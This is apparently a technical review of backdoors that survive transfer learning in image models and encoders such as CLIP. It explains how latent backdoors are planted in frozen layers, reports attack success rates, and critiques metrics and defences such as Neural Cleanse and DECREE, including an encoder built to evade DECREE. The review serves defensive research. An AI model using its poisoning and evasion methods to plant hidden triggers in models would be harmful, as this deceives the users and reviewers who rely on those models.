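# Defences against backdoors that survive transfer learning, and what they cost in accuracy

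## How a backdoor passes from a pretrained model to a fine-tuned one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a neural network's output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The network works normally on other inputs, so routine testing does not reveal the backdoor. In an image classifier, the trigger is usually small, such as a patch of pixels or a sticker on a photographed object, and the backdoor makes the network assign images containing the trigger to one label the attacker chose, called the target class.

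In *BadNets*, an early demonstration of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs on a dataset in which some stop signs carried a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, and were falsely labelled as speed-limit signs. The network's clean accuracy (the share of ordinary test images it classified correctly) was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Its attack success rate, or ASR (the share of triggered images it put in the target class), was 90.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

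In that case, the attacker trained the whole network and delivered it ready to use. Many people who need a classifier instead take a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. Whether a backdoor in the original network survives depends largely on which parts they change.

### Transfer learning and frozen layers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the output of the one before it and computes a new list of numbers, and the last layer produces a score for each class. In an image network, early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The numbers an internal layer outputs are the image's features at that layer.

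Training such a network from scratch takes far more data than most organisations have. The face-recognition network VGG-Face was trained on 2.6 million photographs, and ImageNet, a standard training set for object recognition, holds 14 million images. Transfer learning requires less data because the user downloads a pretrained model, called the teacher, and adapts it into a student model for the new task.

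*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The user copies the first N−1 layers of an N-layer teacher, adds a new last layer with one output for each class of the new task, and trains the result on local data. The user often freezes the first K layers at the teacher's weights, so training changes only the remaining N−K layers. With a 16-layer teacher and K = 14, for instance, only layers 15 and 16 change. If K = 0, every layer can change, and the procedure is full fine-tuning.

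People freeze layers because the teacher's features are already useful for the new task. Reusing them leaves fewer weights to fit, so training needs less computation and, more importantly, less data. A user who retrains every layer with only a few dozen images per class risks overfitting, where the network fits the training images closely but does worse on new ones.

Yao and colleagues note that publishers of teacher models usually specify K in their instructions, and that tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer, which makes K = N−1. A publisher can therefore predict fairly well, and to some extent decide, which of the teacher's layers will reach the student unchanged.

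### Why an ordinary backdoor mostly fails to transfer

An attacker who poisons training data in the ordinary way teaches the network to connect the trigger with an output label through the last layer. A user who builds a student discards the teacher's last layer, and the label with it. The teacher may also never have had the label the attacker wants to target. For example, an attacker who wants a building's face recogniser to mistake strangers for a certain employee cannot plant that rule in a teacher that recognises only celebrities. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (Li, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2019 work, states that transfer learning completely disrupts triggers of this kind and that experiments confirmed this.

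In at least one published case, a backdoor partly survived the retraining of a model's upper layers. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers (the lower layers, which extract visual features), and retrained its three fully connected upper layers from scratch to sort Swedish signs into five classes. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model built the same way from a classifier without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger lowered this second model's accuracy by 2.5 points because it covered part of the sign, and the backdoor lowered the first model's accuracy by roughly eleven points more.

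Gu and colleagues traced the damage to groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. The same neurons fired in the Swedish network. The frozen layers had preserved the part of the backdoor that detected the trigger, but the link from detection to a chosen label was lost. Clean Swedish signs would rarely have activated those neurons during retraining, so their connections to the new classes were probably close to arbitrary. The attacker could therefore cause wrong answers but not choose them, which was enough for this attack because it had no target class and any wrong answer counted as a success.

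### The latent backdoor

To control the answer, an attacker must link the trigger to it without relying on the teacher's last layer. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor does this by tying the trigger to features instead of a label. The attacker collects some images of the intended target class and alters the teacher's weights so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features at an internal layer, Kt, as a genuine image of the target. The attacker then restores the teacher's original output labels, which do not include the target, so nobody can find the target by going through them.

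Layer Kt must come no later than layer K, the last one that the user freezes. A little notation shows why. Let F(x) be the features that an image x produces at layer Kt, and let G stand for all the layers above it in the finished student, so that the student's answer is G(F(x)). For a triggered image x′ and a genuine image t of the target class, the attacker has arranged that

F(x′) ≈ F(t).

Fine-tuning may change G in any way, but it cannot change F, which the user has frozen. F(x′) therefore stays close to F(t), and G gives nearly the same output for both, G(F(x′)) ≈ G(F(t)). Since the user has trained G on clean photographs of the target to label t correctly, G gives x′ that label too. This training supplies the link between the target's features and its label that the teacher lacked.

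Yao and colleagues state in their Lemma 1 that the latent backdoor becomes a working backdoor in the student "with a high probability" if the student's training freezes at least the first Kt layers and the target class is one of the student's labels. Their proof also assumes that the student is accurate, and it takes the probability of a successful attack to equal that accuracy. The argument is informal and sets no bound on how alike the two sets of features must be, so upper layers that magnify small differences could in principle defeat it.

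A backdoor can pass to a fine-tuned model through the layers that fine-tuning leaves frozen. Suppose a company opens its doors with a face recogniser, which it built by taking a 16-layer celebrity recogniser, freezing the first 14 layers and training the top two on photographs of its staff. Unknown to the company, an attacker had altered the celebrity recogniser so that any face with a certain coloured square beside it produces the features of a woman named Anna at layer 14. The backdoor is inactive at first because Anna does not work there and the recogniser has no label for her. When the company hires her, it adds her as a class and retrains the top two layers with her photographs included. Those layers now map Anna's features to her name, so a stranger who shows the camera the coloured square gets in as Anna, although nobody at the company has handled a poisoned image.

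This example shows both conditions of the lemma. If the company had never hired Anna, the square would have been useless for impersonating her. If it had let layer 14 and the layers beneath it change, training could have destroyed the match between the square and her face. Li points out that the name on the label makes no difference, as long as the student model's class contains the same person. How long the attacker waits doesn't matter much either. *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the slides of a conference talk by Yao, Li and colleagues on the same attack, gives the example of a doctoral student who plants a backdoor targeting her adviser's face in a teacher model that her department will later adopt. Five years after planting it, she uses the backdoor to approve her own thesis.

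### What the 2019 experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In three, the teacher and student models had the same kind of task but different classes. In the fourth, the user turned a face recogniser into an iris recogniser. The trigger was always a square covering 4% of the image, placed in the bottom right corner. The attacker had between 3 and 50 images of the target class, none of which appeared in the student's training data, and the user froze the layers that the attacker expected to be frozen.

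| Task | Teacher's classes | Student's classes | Frozen layers | ASR | Student's clean accuracy, backdoored teacher | Student's clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | German signs | 17 US signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | About 2,600 people | 65 other people | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
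| Irises | Faces, as above | 520 people's irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

On digits, traffic signs and irises, the student fine-tuned from the backdoored teacher was as accurate as the one fine-tuned from the clean teacher, or very slightly more accurate. A user who checked only accuracy on clean inputs would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The result was different for faces, where the student from the backdoored teacher lost 5.6 points of accuracy and its error rate on clean photographs roughly tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. Yao and colleagues still call the two accuracies "comparable", and the slides of the talk list the drop under a heading that says the attack does not compromise accuracy. Both descriptions understate the loss. When they varied which layer held the backdoor and how many layers the user froze, the loss on faces stayed between 3.4 and 6.0 points. A user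 might still not notice it, because that requires a comparison with a student trained from a clean version of the same teacher, which someone who has downloaded a single model from a single source does not have.

The results also fit the lemma only loosely. If the chance of a successful attack equalled the student's accuracy, the trigger should have worked on about 86% of traffic signs, but it worked on all of them. One likely reason is that the attacker has pushed all the triggered images towards the same set of features, so the student tends to classify them the same way. Genuine photographs of a class vary more, and the student misclassifies some of them.

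The attack was less effective, but still often succeeded, when the attacker knew less about the target. With a single image of the target class, the average ASR was 46.6% on digits, 70.1% on traffic signs, 78.6% on irises and 92.4% on faces. Yao and colleagues attribute the low rate for digits to the small size of that network, which leaves less room to adjust its features; most teacher models used in practice are large.

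The attack also worked with target images from a different source than the student's training data, which a real attacker would probably have to use. Smartphone photographs of US stop signs gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Five headshots of the target from the web, cropped to the iris, gave 90.8% against an iris recogniser trained on eight volunteers, and ten low-resolution headshots of a politician gave 99.8%. One teacher could carry backdoors against several people at once, with the ASR staying near 100% for up to three politicians and falling to 60% with nine.

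The attacker's main technical limit was how early in the network the backdoor could be placed. On all four tasks, the earliest layer at which the attack worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. Targeting earlier layers greatly reduced the attack success rate, though Yao and colleagues thought that an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed there.

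### Later inherited backdoors

The 2019 teacher was an ordinary classifier. Many teachers since then have been encoders, networks that turn an image into features and have no classification layer. Developers often train them by self-supervised learning, using unlabelled images or images paired with captions instead of labelled classes. Jia, Liu and Gong attacked encoders of this kind in *BadEncoder* (2021). A user builds a classifier by adding a classification layer to the encoder. In the paper's experiments, several classifiers for different tasks inherited the backdoor from one encoder, with high ASR and no loss of accuracy. The attack worked on small research encoders and on two public ones, Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A single compromised file can thus affect a wider range of classifiers than in 2019, when the attacker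 targeted one class that a student might or might not add.

More recent attacks do not depend on frozen layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that show almost no effect in the published encoder and become active when a user fine-tunes it on clean data. According to the paper, some earlier attacks of this type relied on layers that the user leaves frozen, while others, including a 2025 attack on language models by Gloaguen and colleagues, assumed that the new task closely resembled the old one. The new attack still works when the user fine-tunes every layer. On a 45-class set of aerial scenes, using ResNet-50, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87% after it, and the fine-tuned classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.9%. The 2019 latent backdoor reached an ASR of about 2% in the same test.

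Lemma 1 cannot explain this, because no layer is guaranteed to stay fixed. Jin and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their attacker trains the encoder on the backdoor and the user's likely task together, so that both use the same features. Clean fine-tuning should then change those features little, because the user's task also depends on them. In support of this, they found that encoders that had learned the clean task better before release tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, although the correlation was moderate (r = 0.54).

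The attacker must still guess roughly what the user will do and what the target class will look like. Jin and colleagues backdoored an encoder to attack a classifier for photographs of house numbers. When the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits instead, the share of images that the trigger flipped to the target class fell from 45% to 0.04%, even though the labels were the same ten digits in both cases.

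### Where a defender can act

Someone who builds a student model from another party's teacher model can defend against a backdoor before, during or after fine-tuning, and whenever the finished classifier receives an input.

Before fine-tuning, the defender has the teacher's weights and whatever is known about where they came from. Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that people often obtained pretrained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored copy. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still recommends checking the origin and integrity of model files. The defender can also search the weights for signs of a trigger, but this is difficult for an inherited backdoor because the target class may not exist yet and an encoder has no classes to search.

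During fine-tuning, the defender chooses how many layers to freeze. This choice directly affects the first condition of Lemma 1 and is the only step in the attack that the defender fully controls. Freezing fewer layers requires more data, can lower accuracy, and does not guarantee protection against backdoors of the 2026 kind.

After fine-tuning, the student's labels include the latent backdoor's target class, and the defender has a complete classifier to examine and their own clean data. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish several aims a defender may have at this stage: detecting whether a backdoor is present, reconstructing the trigger, and repairing the model while keeping it useful. A defender may also want a proof that no trigger of some restricted type can work. All of these are limited by how much clean data and computing time the defender has.

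The defender's remaining chance comes when the classifier is in use. Without changing the model's weights, the defender can alter each incoming image to try to break the trigger, or reject suspicious-looking images. Abbasi and colleagues list delay and false alarms as drawbacks, and warn that triggers that adapt to the image can get past such filters. However, this is normally the first time the defender can examine a triggered image, because the attacker didn't need any in the user's training data and the user's own test images are clean.

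## Setting up the test: what to measure and against what baseline

A person who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded teacher model does not know the trigger, so they can measure the student's accuracy on clean images but not how often an attack would succeed. Evidence about defences therefore comes from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor themselves, apply a defence and then try the trigger. A defender can do the same with a copy of the teacher. The result depends heavily on what the experimenters count as a successful attack and which baseline they use.

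### Clean accuracy, ASR and flip rate

Suppose a test set has N images. For each image x, let y be its correct label, f(x) the student's answer, and T(x) the same image with the trigger added. Let t be the target class. Then:

Clean accuracy = (number of images with f(x) = y) / N

ASR = (number of images with f(T(x)) = t) / N

Flip rate = (number of images with y ≠ t, f(x) ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) / (number of images with y ≠ t)

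ASR counts every triggered image that the student assigns to the target class, including images that belong there and images that it would have put there by mistake without the trigger. The flip rate counts only the answers that the trigger changed.

Jin and colleagues report ASR and flip rate in this form, but definitions vary. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), for example, measures ASR only on images from outside the target class, but still includes the student's ordinary mistakes. ASRs from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

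### Why ASR needs a base rate

The difference matters most when there are few classes. In Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, the classifier decides only whether each image shows a tumour. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-50 encoders on images from three hospitals and tested the students on a fourth (hospital 3 in the dataset's numbering), with "no tumour" as the target class. The 2019 latent backdoor had a flip rate of only 1.89% in this test, although its ASR of 57.02% would suggest that the attack worked more often than not.

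To see where the other 55 points came from, split the ASR into its parts:

ASR = p·a + (1 − p)·(e + r)

Here p is the share of test images that belong to the target class, and a is the share of those that the student still assigns to that class when they carry the trigger. Among images from other classes, e is the share that the student assigns to the target class both with and without the trigger, and r is the flip rate.

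About half of the Camelyon17 images seem to show no tumour. When the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, the student with the latent backdoor was 99.1% accurate and had an ASR of 50.7%. A perfect classifier with no backdoor would have almost the same ASR if p were one half. If p is also one half at hospital 3, then a + e must be about 1.12. Since a cannot exceed 1, the student must have been calling at least 12% of the tumour images tumour-free even without a trigger, which is plausible given its clean accuracy of only 83.3%. Leaving out the target class, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* does, would therefore still have given an ASR of at least 14%, about seven times the flip rate.

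The choice of measure also changes how attacks compare. Jin and colleagues' own attack had an ASR of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81% in the same test. Its ASR was 1.6 times that of the latent backdoor, while its flip rate was 38 times as high.

The distortion is smaller with ten classes, but it can still make a failed backdoor appear to work. Jin and colleagues' house-number backdoor failed to transfer to handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), where its flip rate was 0.04%, but its ASR was still 10.37%. The target class was the digit 2, and the student classified 10.32% of the images as a 2 even without the trigger, because about one digit in ten is a 2.

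The same reasoning applies to RESISC, the set of aerial scenes on which Jin and colleagues tested most defences. It has 45 classes, so if they are of equal size, a student with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 2.2%. The latent backdoor's ASR on RESISC was 2.26%, which is no evidence that it worked. A defence that lowers ASR to about 2% on RESISC has done as well as it should. If ASR fell to zero, the trigger would be stopping the student from recognising real members of the target class.

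ASR is much easier to interpret when reported with the share of clean test images that the student assigns to the target class. Measuring this share requires no extra runs, since the clean images have to go through the student anyway.

Neither ASR nor flip rate measures whether the model labels triggered images correctly. With a defence in place, a model might label a triggered stop sign as a yield sign instead of a speed-limit sign, which is still wrong. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. If ASR and robust accuracy add up to nearly 100%, the defence has restored the correct label to almost every image it kept out of the target class. Robust accuracy would also detect damage like that in Gu and colleagues' Swedish traffic-sign classifier, where the trigger caused errors but no longer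 led to a chosen label.

### A student built from a clean teacher

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measured accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for both the backdoored model and a matching clean model, using the same triggered images. For inherited backdoors, the matching model is a student fine-tuned from a clean version of the teacher on the same data.

This comparison shows how much accuracy is lost to the backdoor itself. In the 2019 face task, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. If a defence lowered it no further, an experimenter who compared the defended student only with the undefended one would see no loss. The user would still have a less accurate model than someone who had started from a clean teacher, which matters if they could download a different teacher.

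A student built from a clean encoder also shows what the trigger does when there is no backdoor. An attacker who optimises a pattern can sometimes find one that fools an ordinary network, and repairing the teacher won't fix that. This may apply to Jin and colleagues' trigger, because they optimised it to fool simulated students fine-tuned on clean data. Their tables give no ASR for a student built from a clean encoder. Another of their experiments suggests that the trigger does little by itself, because ASR fell to zero when the user's data included correctly labelled clean copies of every image the attacker had poisoned.

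Experimenters should also run the defence on the clean student. A user rarely knows whether a teacher has a backdoor, so most people who apply a defence will be applying it to a clean model, and they need to know how much accuracy they will lose. Clean models are also the only way to measure a detection method's false alarms. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, and found that most did not discuss the defence's effect on a clean model. Many did not even report its effect on a backdoored model's accuracy. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave an ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, gave clean accuracy.

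### Other conditions to fix in advance

The experimenter has to decide what the attacker knows. If the attacker knows too little, the backdoor can fail without any defence, as it did on the handwritten digits, and every defence then looks good. A useful test therefore starts with an attack that works when there is no defence, from an attacker who has correctly guessed the user's task and, for a latent backdoor, which layers the user will freeze.

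The defender's resources matter just as much. Many defences need clean data, and Abad and colleagues object that a defender who downloads a model seldom has the data it was trained on. Someone who fine-tunes a teacher has labelled images for the student's task, but they may not have many, and they usually have none of the teacher's training images. Some defences need more than data. MIMIC, which repairs an encoder by distillation, needs a clean reference encoder, and a user who had a suitable one could often fine-tune that instead.

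Results can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets, for example, the order of the training images. When Jin and colleagues let the user's data include clean copies of a quarter of the images that the attacker had poisoned, the mean ASR over repeated runs was 46.66%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 48.89 points. An interval that wide probably means that the backdoor survived almost intact in some runs and nearly vanished in others, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. For a detector, the experimenter also needs a rule for combining the runs. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a detector counted as successful only if it named the correct target class in at least half of the runs.

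There should also be a limit on lost accuracy, because any defence can remove a backdoor by ruining the model. The same researchers stopped pruning once clean accuracy fell by more than 5%. For another defence, which clips large weights, they tried a range of strengths and reported the strongest that stayed within that limit. How strict the limit should be depends on how the model will be used, as covered in the section on how much accuracy to give up. The limit needs to be set before the test, or the experimenter can choose whichever setting makes the defence look best or worst.

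Tests of defences that reject suspicious images also need a rule for scoring the rejected images. If the experimenter leaves them out of the count, a filter that throws away most clean images can appear to have no effect on accuracy. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) counts a rejected clean image as a mistake, so rejection can lower clean accuracy but never raise it.

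The hardest condition to meet is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers, but by their own count about 58% of the papers address them. The count is more reliable than the remark, although some of those papers may not have built a strong attacker.

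The choice of dataset can matter as much as any of these. Over 73% of the defences in the survey were tested on the small, low-resolution datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. When Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences, many failed on ImageNet-1K, and several left the model with an accuracy close to zero.

### The defence effectiveness rating

A defence that lowers both ASR and accuracy is hard to rank against another that lowers both by different amounts. Many papers combine the two in a defence effectiveness rating, or DER, which *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) gives as:

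DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1) / 2

DER uses the drops in ASR and accuracy from the backdoored model before the defence, each expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. A DER of 1 means that ASR fell from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a DER of 50% is a failure.

A high DER can hide a ruined model. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compared several defences on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. One of them was Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), which removes channels that it judges, from their weights, to be especially sensitive to a trigger. Applied to a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, CLP reduced ASR from 99.97% to 0.25% and accuracy from 61.98% to 35.09%. The rating is:

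DER = (0.9972 − 0.2689 + 1) / 2 = 0.8641

The model lost 43% of its correct answers and still had a DER of 86.41%. (The formula printed in the paper swaps ASR and accuracy, but its reported ratings follow the standard version.) In the same test, another pruning defence, RNP, reduced ASR to 0.09% and left accuracy at 61.19%, for a DER of 99.45%. The ratings differ by only 13 points, although the RNP model is still usable and the first model hardly is.

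The problem is that DER gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. A defence that didn't reduce accuracy but left ASR at 27% would have had the same rating as CLP. That result would be a serious security flaw in a door lock but might be a good trade-off in a photo-sorting program.

DER also has the faults of the ASR and the baseline used to calculate it. On Camelyon17, Jin and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 97.78% when the training and test images came from the same hospitals. Removing the backdoor completely would have reduced this to about 50%, so even a perfect defence would have had a DER of only about 74%. And because the formula starts from the backdoored model's accuracy, it doesn't count any accuracy already lost to the backdoor. DER is useful for sorting a long list of defences on one task, but a user choosing between them needs the ASR and the accuracy separately.

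### The 2019 and 2026 evaluations

Most of the direct evidence on defences against inherited backdoors in the following sections comes from two sets of experiments.

| | Yao and colleagues, 2019 | Jin and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Latent backdoor at layer 14 | Poison-then-Hide, trained into the whole encoder |
| Teacher | 16-layer VGG-Face | Mainly ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
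| Student's task | Recognising 65 people | Sorting aerial scenes into 45 classes |
| Layers the user retrains | Top two, except where the defence is to retrain more | All |
| Trigger | Square covering 4% of the image | Faint pattern across the whole image |
| Number of defences | Four | Seven |
| Repeat runs of the defence tests | None stated | Five seeds |

Yao and colleagues tested defences on the face task because the attack was strongest there. The student model had about 6,000 training images, roughly 90 per person. They tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger by optimisation, as well as fine-pruning, blurring the input images, and retraining more layers than the teacher's publisher recommends. For the last three, they varied the strength of the defence and plotted attack success rate and accuracy at each setting to show the trade-off.

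Their ASR is less likely to be inflated than the Camelyon17 figure. They added the trigger to about 3,000 photographs of 31 people outside the student's 65 classes, so no test image belonged to the target class. The student still had to assign each photograph to one of those classes, but if it spread its answers evenly, it would have picked the target only about 1.5% of the time, which is too little to affect an ASR of 100%.

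The main weakness of the 2019 tests is that they cover only one task, one teacher and one way of planting the backdoor, with no repeat runs or error bars for the defences. They also predate the widespread use of self-supervised encoders.

Jin and colleagues tested a wider range of defences. Neural Cleanse and DECREE search for a trigger, and DECREE does so without class labels. Fine-pruning and MIMIC are meant to repair the model, while MARTINI reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. DeDe filters out suspicious inputs. CLIP-Inspector is designed to find and repair backdoors in CLIP models, so they tested it on five backdoored CLIP models instead of ResNet-50. They also tested Neural Cleanse and DECREE on ten clean models to check for false alarms.

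In these tests, the attacker and the user had different images from the same dataset, which favours the attacker. Jin and colleagues also tested the attack on data from a different source, but without the defences. For the defences, they report plain ASR but no flip rate, which matters little with 45 classes.

A more serious limitation is that Jin and colleagues list only one setting for each defence. Their fine-pruning removed 20% of the channels in each convolutional layer of the network's last two stages, so the result is one point on a curve that the 2019 experiments traced in full. A different percentage might have done better or worse. Some defences were also tested outside the conditions they were designed for. CLIP-Inspector was designed for models adapted by prompt tuning, which adjusts a small set of the model's inputs and leaves its weights unchanged, and Jin and colleagues modified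 it for full fine-tuning.

The two evaluations share only two defences, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, and differ in attack, task and trigger. In 2019, retraining every layer was a possible defence. The 2026 evaluation assumed full fine-tuning from the start, so all seven of its defences were tested against a backdoor that could already survive it. Jin and colleagues did not run the newer defences against a latent backdoor in frozen layers.

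In both cases, the researchers tested their own attack against defences they had configured themselves. A poorly tuned defence and a strong attack produce the same result, and researchers presenting a new attack have little incentive to look for the settings that would defeat it. The 2019 result for Neural Cleanse is less suspect because all four members of that team had helped invent Neural Cleanse and presumably knew how to run it.

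When a defence succeeded, the result went against this incentive, so careless tuning by the experimenters is unlikely to explain it. But neither team redesigned its attack to get past the defence that stopped it, so the success shows only that the defence can stop the attack as published. An attacker who knew about the defence might still find a way around it.

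## Searching for a hidden trigger before and after fine-tuning

A defender who could recover the trigger would know that a model has a backdoor, which label it targets and which pattern to train the model to ignore. Trigger inversion is an attempt to recover the trigger by optimisation, using the model's weights and some clean images. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard method, which searches for a trigger one label at a time.

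### How Neural Cleanse works

Wang and colleagues detect backdoors by looking for a label that images can reach through an unusually small change. Getting a clean traffic-sign classifier to label every image a stop sign usually means changing a large part of each image. If the classifier has a backdoor that targets stop signs, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends every image to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, which attackers tend to keep small so that nobody notices it.

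For each label t, the search adjusts a pattern, Δ, which is an image-sized array of colours, and a mask, m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. An image x then becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A pixel keeps its original colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. Over a set of clean images, the search uses gradient descent to minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

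The first term is the classification loss, which is large when the model does not assign x′ to label t. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search to keep the mask small while the pattern still made the model classify more than 99% of the images as t.

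Repeating this for every label gives one mask size per label. For a label with mask size s,

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. One or two extreme labels hardly affect it. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

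Suppose a student has nine labels, with masks of 30, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 104, 107 and 112 pixels. The median is 97. The distances from it are 67, 9, 5, 2, 0, 3, 7, 10 and 15, and their median is 7. The label with the 30-pixel mask has an index of 67 / (1.4826 × 7) = 6.5, and the next highest index is 1.4. If the smallest mask had covered 80 pixels, its index would have been 1.6 and the defender would have seen nothing unusual. A backdoor escapes this test whenever the search fails to find a pattern for the target label that is much smaller than the patterns for other labels.

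Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers: four that they had backdoored by poisoning the training data, and two face recognisers backdoored by another team. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and none of the clean versions had an index above 2. However, in a model that recognised 1,283 people, the search flagged 23 harmless labels along with the real target. Checking every label in that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Running the full search only on the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the rest reduced this to 1.3 hours.

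Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but this is not the probability that it has a backdoor. If the mask sizes of clean labels followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold by chance. The clean version of the same recogniser had none, so the sizes evidently do not follow that distribution closely. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a defender should check it on clean models of the same kind.

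### Why latent backdoors are harder to find

Neural Cleanse needs a label to search for. A teacher with a latent backdoor has no label for the target, so Yao and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot use Neural Cleanse on it.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Neural Cleanse detected a backdoored encoder only when the classifier built on the encoder had a class for the attacker's target. The backdoor gave triggered images the features of a photographed digit 1 from a set of house numbers. Of the three classifiers tested, the one for house numbers had an anomaly index of 2.18, just enough to raise an alarm. The other two, for everyday objects and German traffic signs, had no class for the digit, and their indices were 1.23 and 1.49. Those two classifiers may well have been safe from this attacker, but a defender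 would have been wrong to conclude from their results that the encoder was clean.

Once the student model has the target's label, a search can look for a trigger that produces it. Yao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their backdoored 65-person face recogniser, using the student's training data, but the pattern it recovered was very different from the real trigger. They count this as a failure and attribute it to Neural Cleanse searching all the way from the input to the final label, while the attacker's manipulation ends at an internal layer. They offer this explanation as intuition and give no experiment to support it.

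The intuition is at best incomplete. The student as a whole assigns the target's label to triggered images, so the search could return the real trigger. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had also manipulated only the encoder's features, yet Neural Cleanse flagged the classifier whose labels included the target's.

The search can detect a backdoor even when the pattern it recovers doesn't match the real trigger. In two face recognisers Wang and colleagues obtained from another team, the recovered patterns were in a different part of the image from the real triggers and had masks less than a fifth as large, but both models had an anomaly index above 3. Yao and colleagues describe the mismatch in their student model but don't report an anomaly index, so it is unclear whether the target's label stood out.

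The size of the trigger may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues had found an ordinary backdoor in a very similar 65-person recogniser, also fine-tuned from VGG-Face, without flagging any harmless labels. That trigger covered about 1% of the image, compared with 4% for the latent backdoor's trigger. With a larger trigger, the target's smallest mask can be closer in size to those of the other labels.

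### Searching an encoder without labels

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues designed for encoders, instead searches for a trigger that makes the encoder produce similar features for all images, whatever they show. A trigger should have this effect if an attacker has tied it to one set of features.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. In a backdoored encoder, the features of 1,024 ordinary photographs had an average similarity of 0.24, and adding the trigger to the photographs raised it to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

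DECREE uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but solves a different problem:

minimise |m|, subject to: average of cos(E(x′), E(z′)) > 0.99

Here E gives the encoder's features, and the average is over pairs of images, x and z, that both carry the pattern. The defender divides the mask size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. Roughly, this means a pattern covering less than a tenth of the image is enough to give all images similar features. One search covers the whole encoder, and on small encoders it took 15 to 20 seconds. The images do not have to come from the encoder's training data.

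Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and two of the clean ones. The test somewhat favoured the defender, because the researchers kept only backdoors that worked very well, such as those with an ASR of at least 99% when the target was an image. They also built an encoder to evade DECREE by making triggered images less alike. Its mask size of 0.14 was above the threshold, so DECREE did not flag it, but its ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. An attacker might accept that loss.

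In principle, DECREE could find a latent backdoor in a teacher before fine-tuning. The trigger gives all images nearly the same features at layer Kt, and a square covering 4% of the image is well below the threshold. The defender would not know which layer the attacker had chosen but could repeat the search at several. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on attacks against self-supervised encoders, so its success against the 2019 attack is only an inference.

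### Faint triggers that cover the whole image

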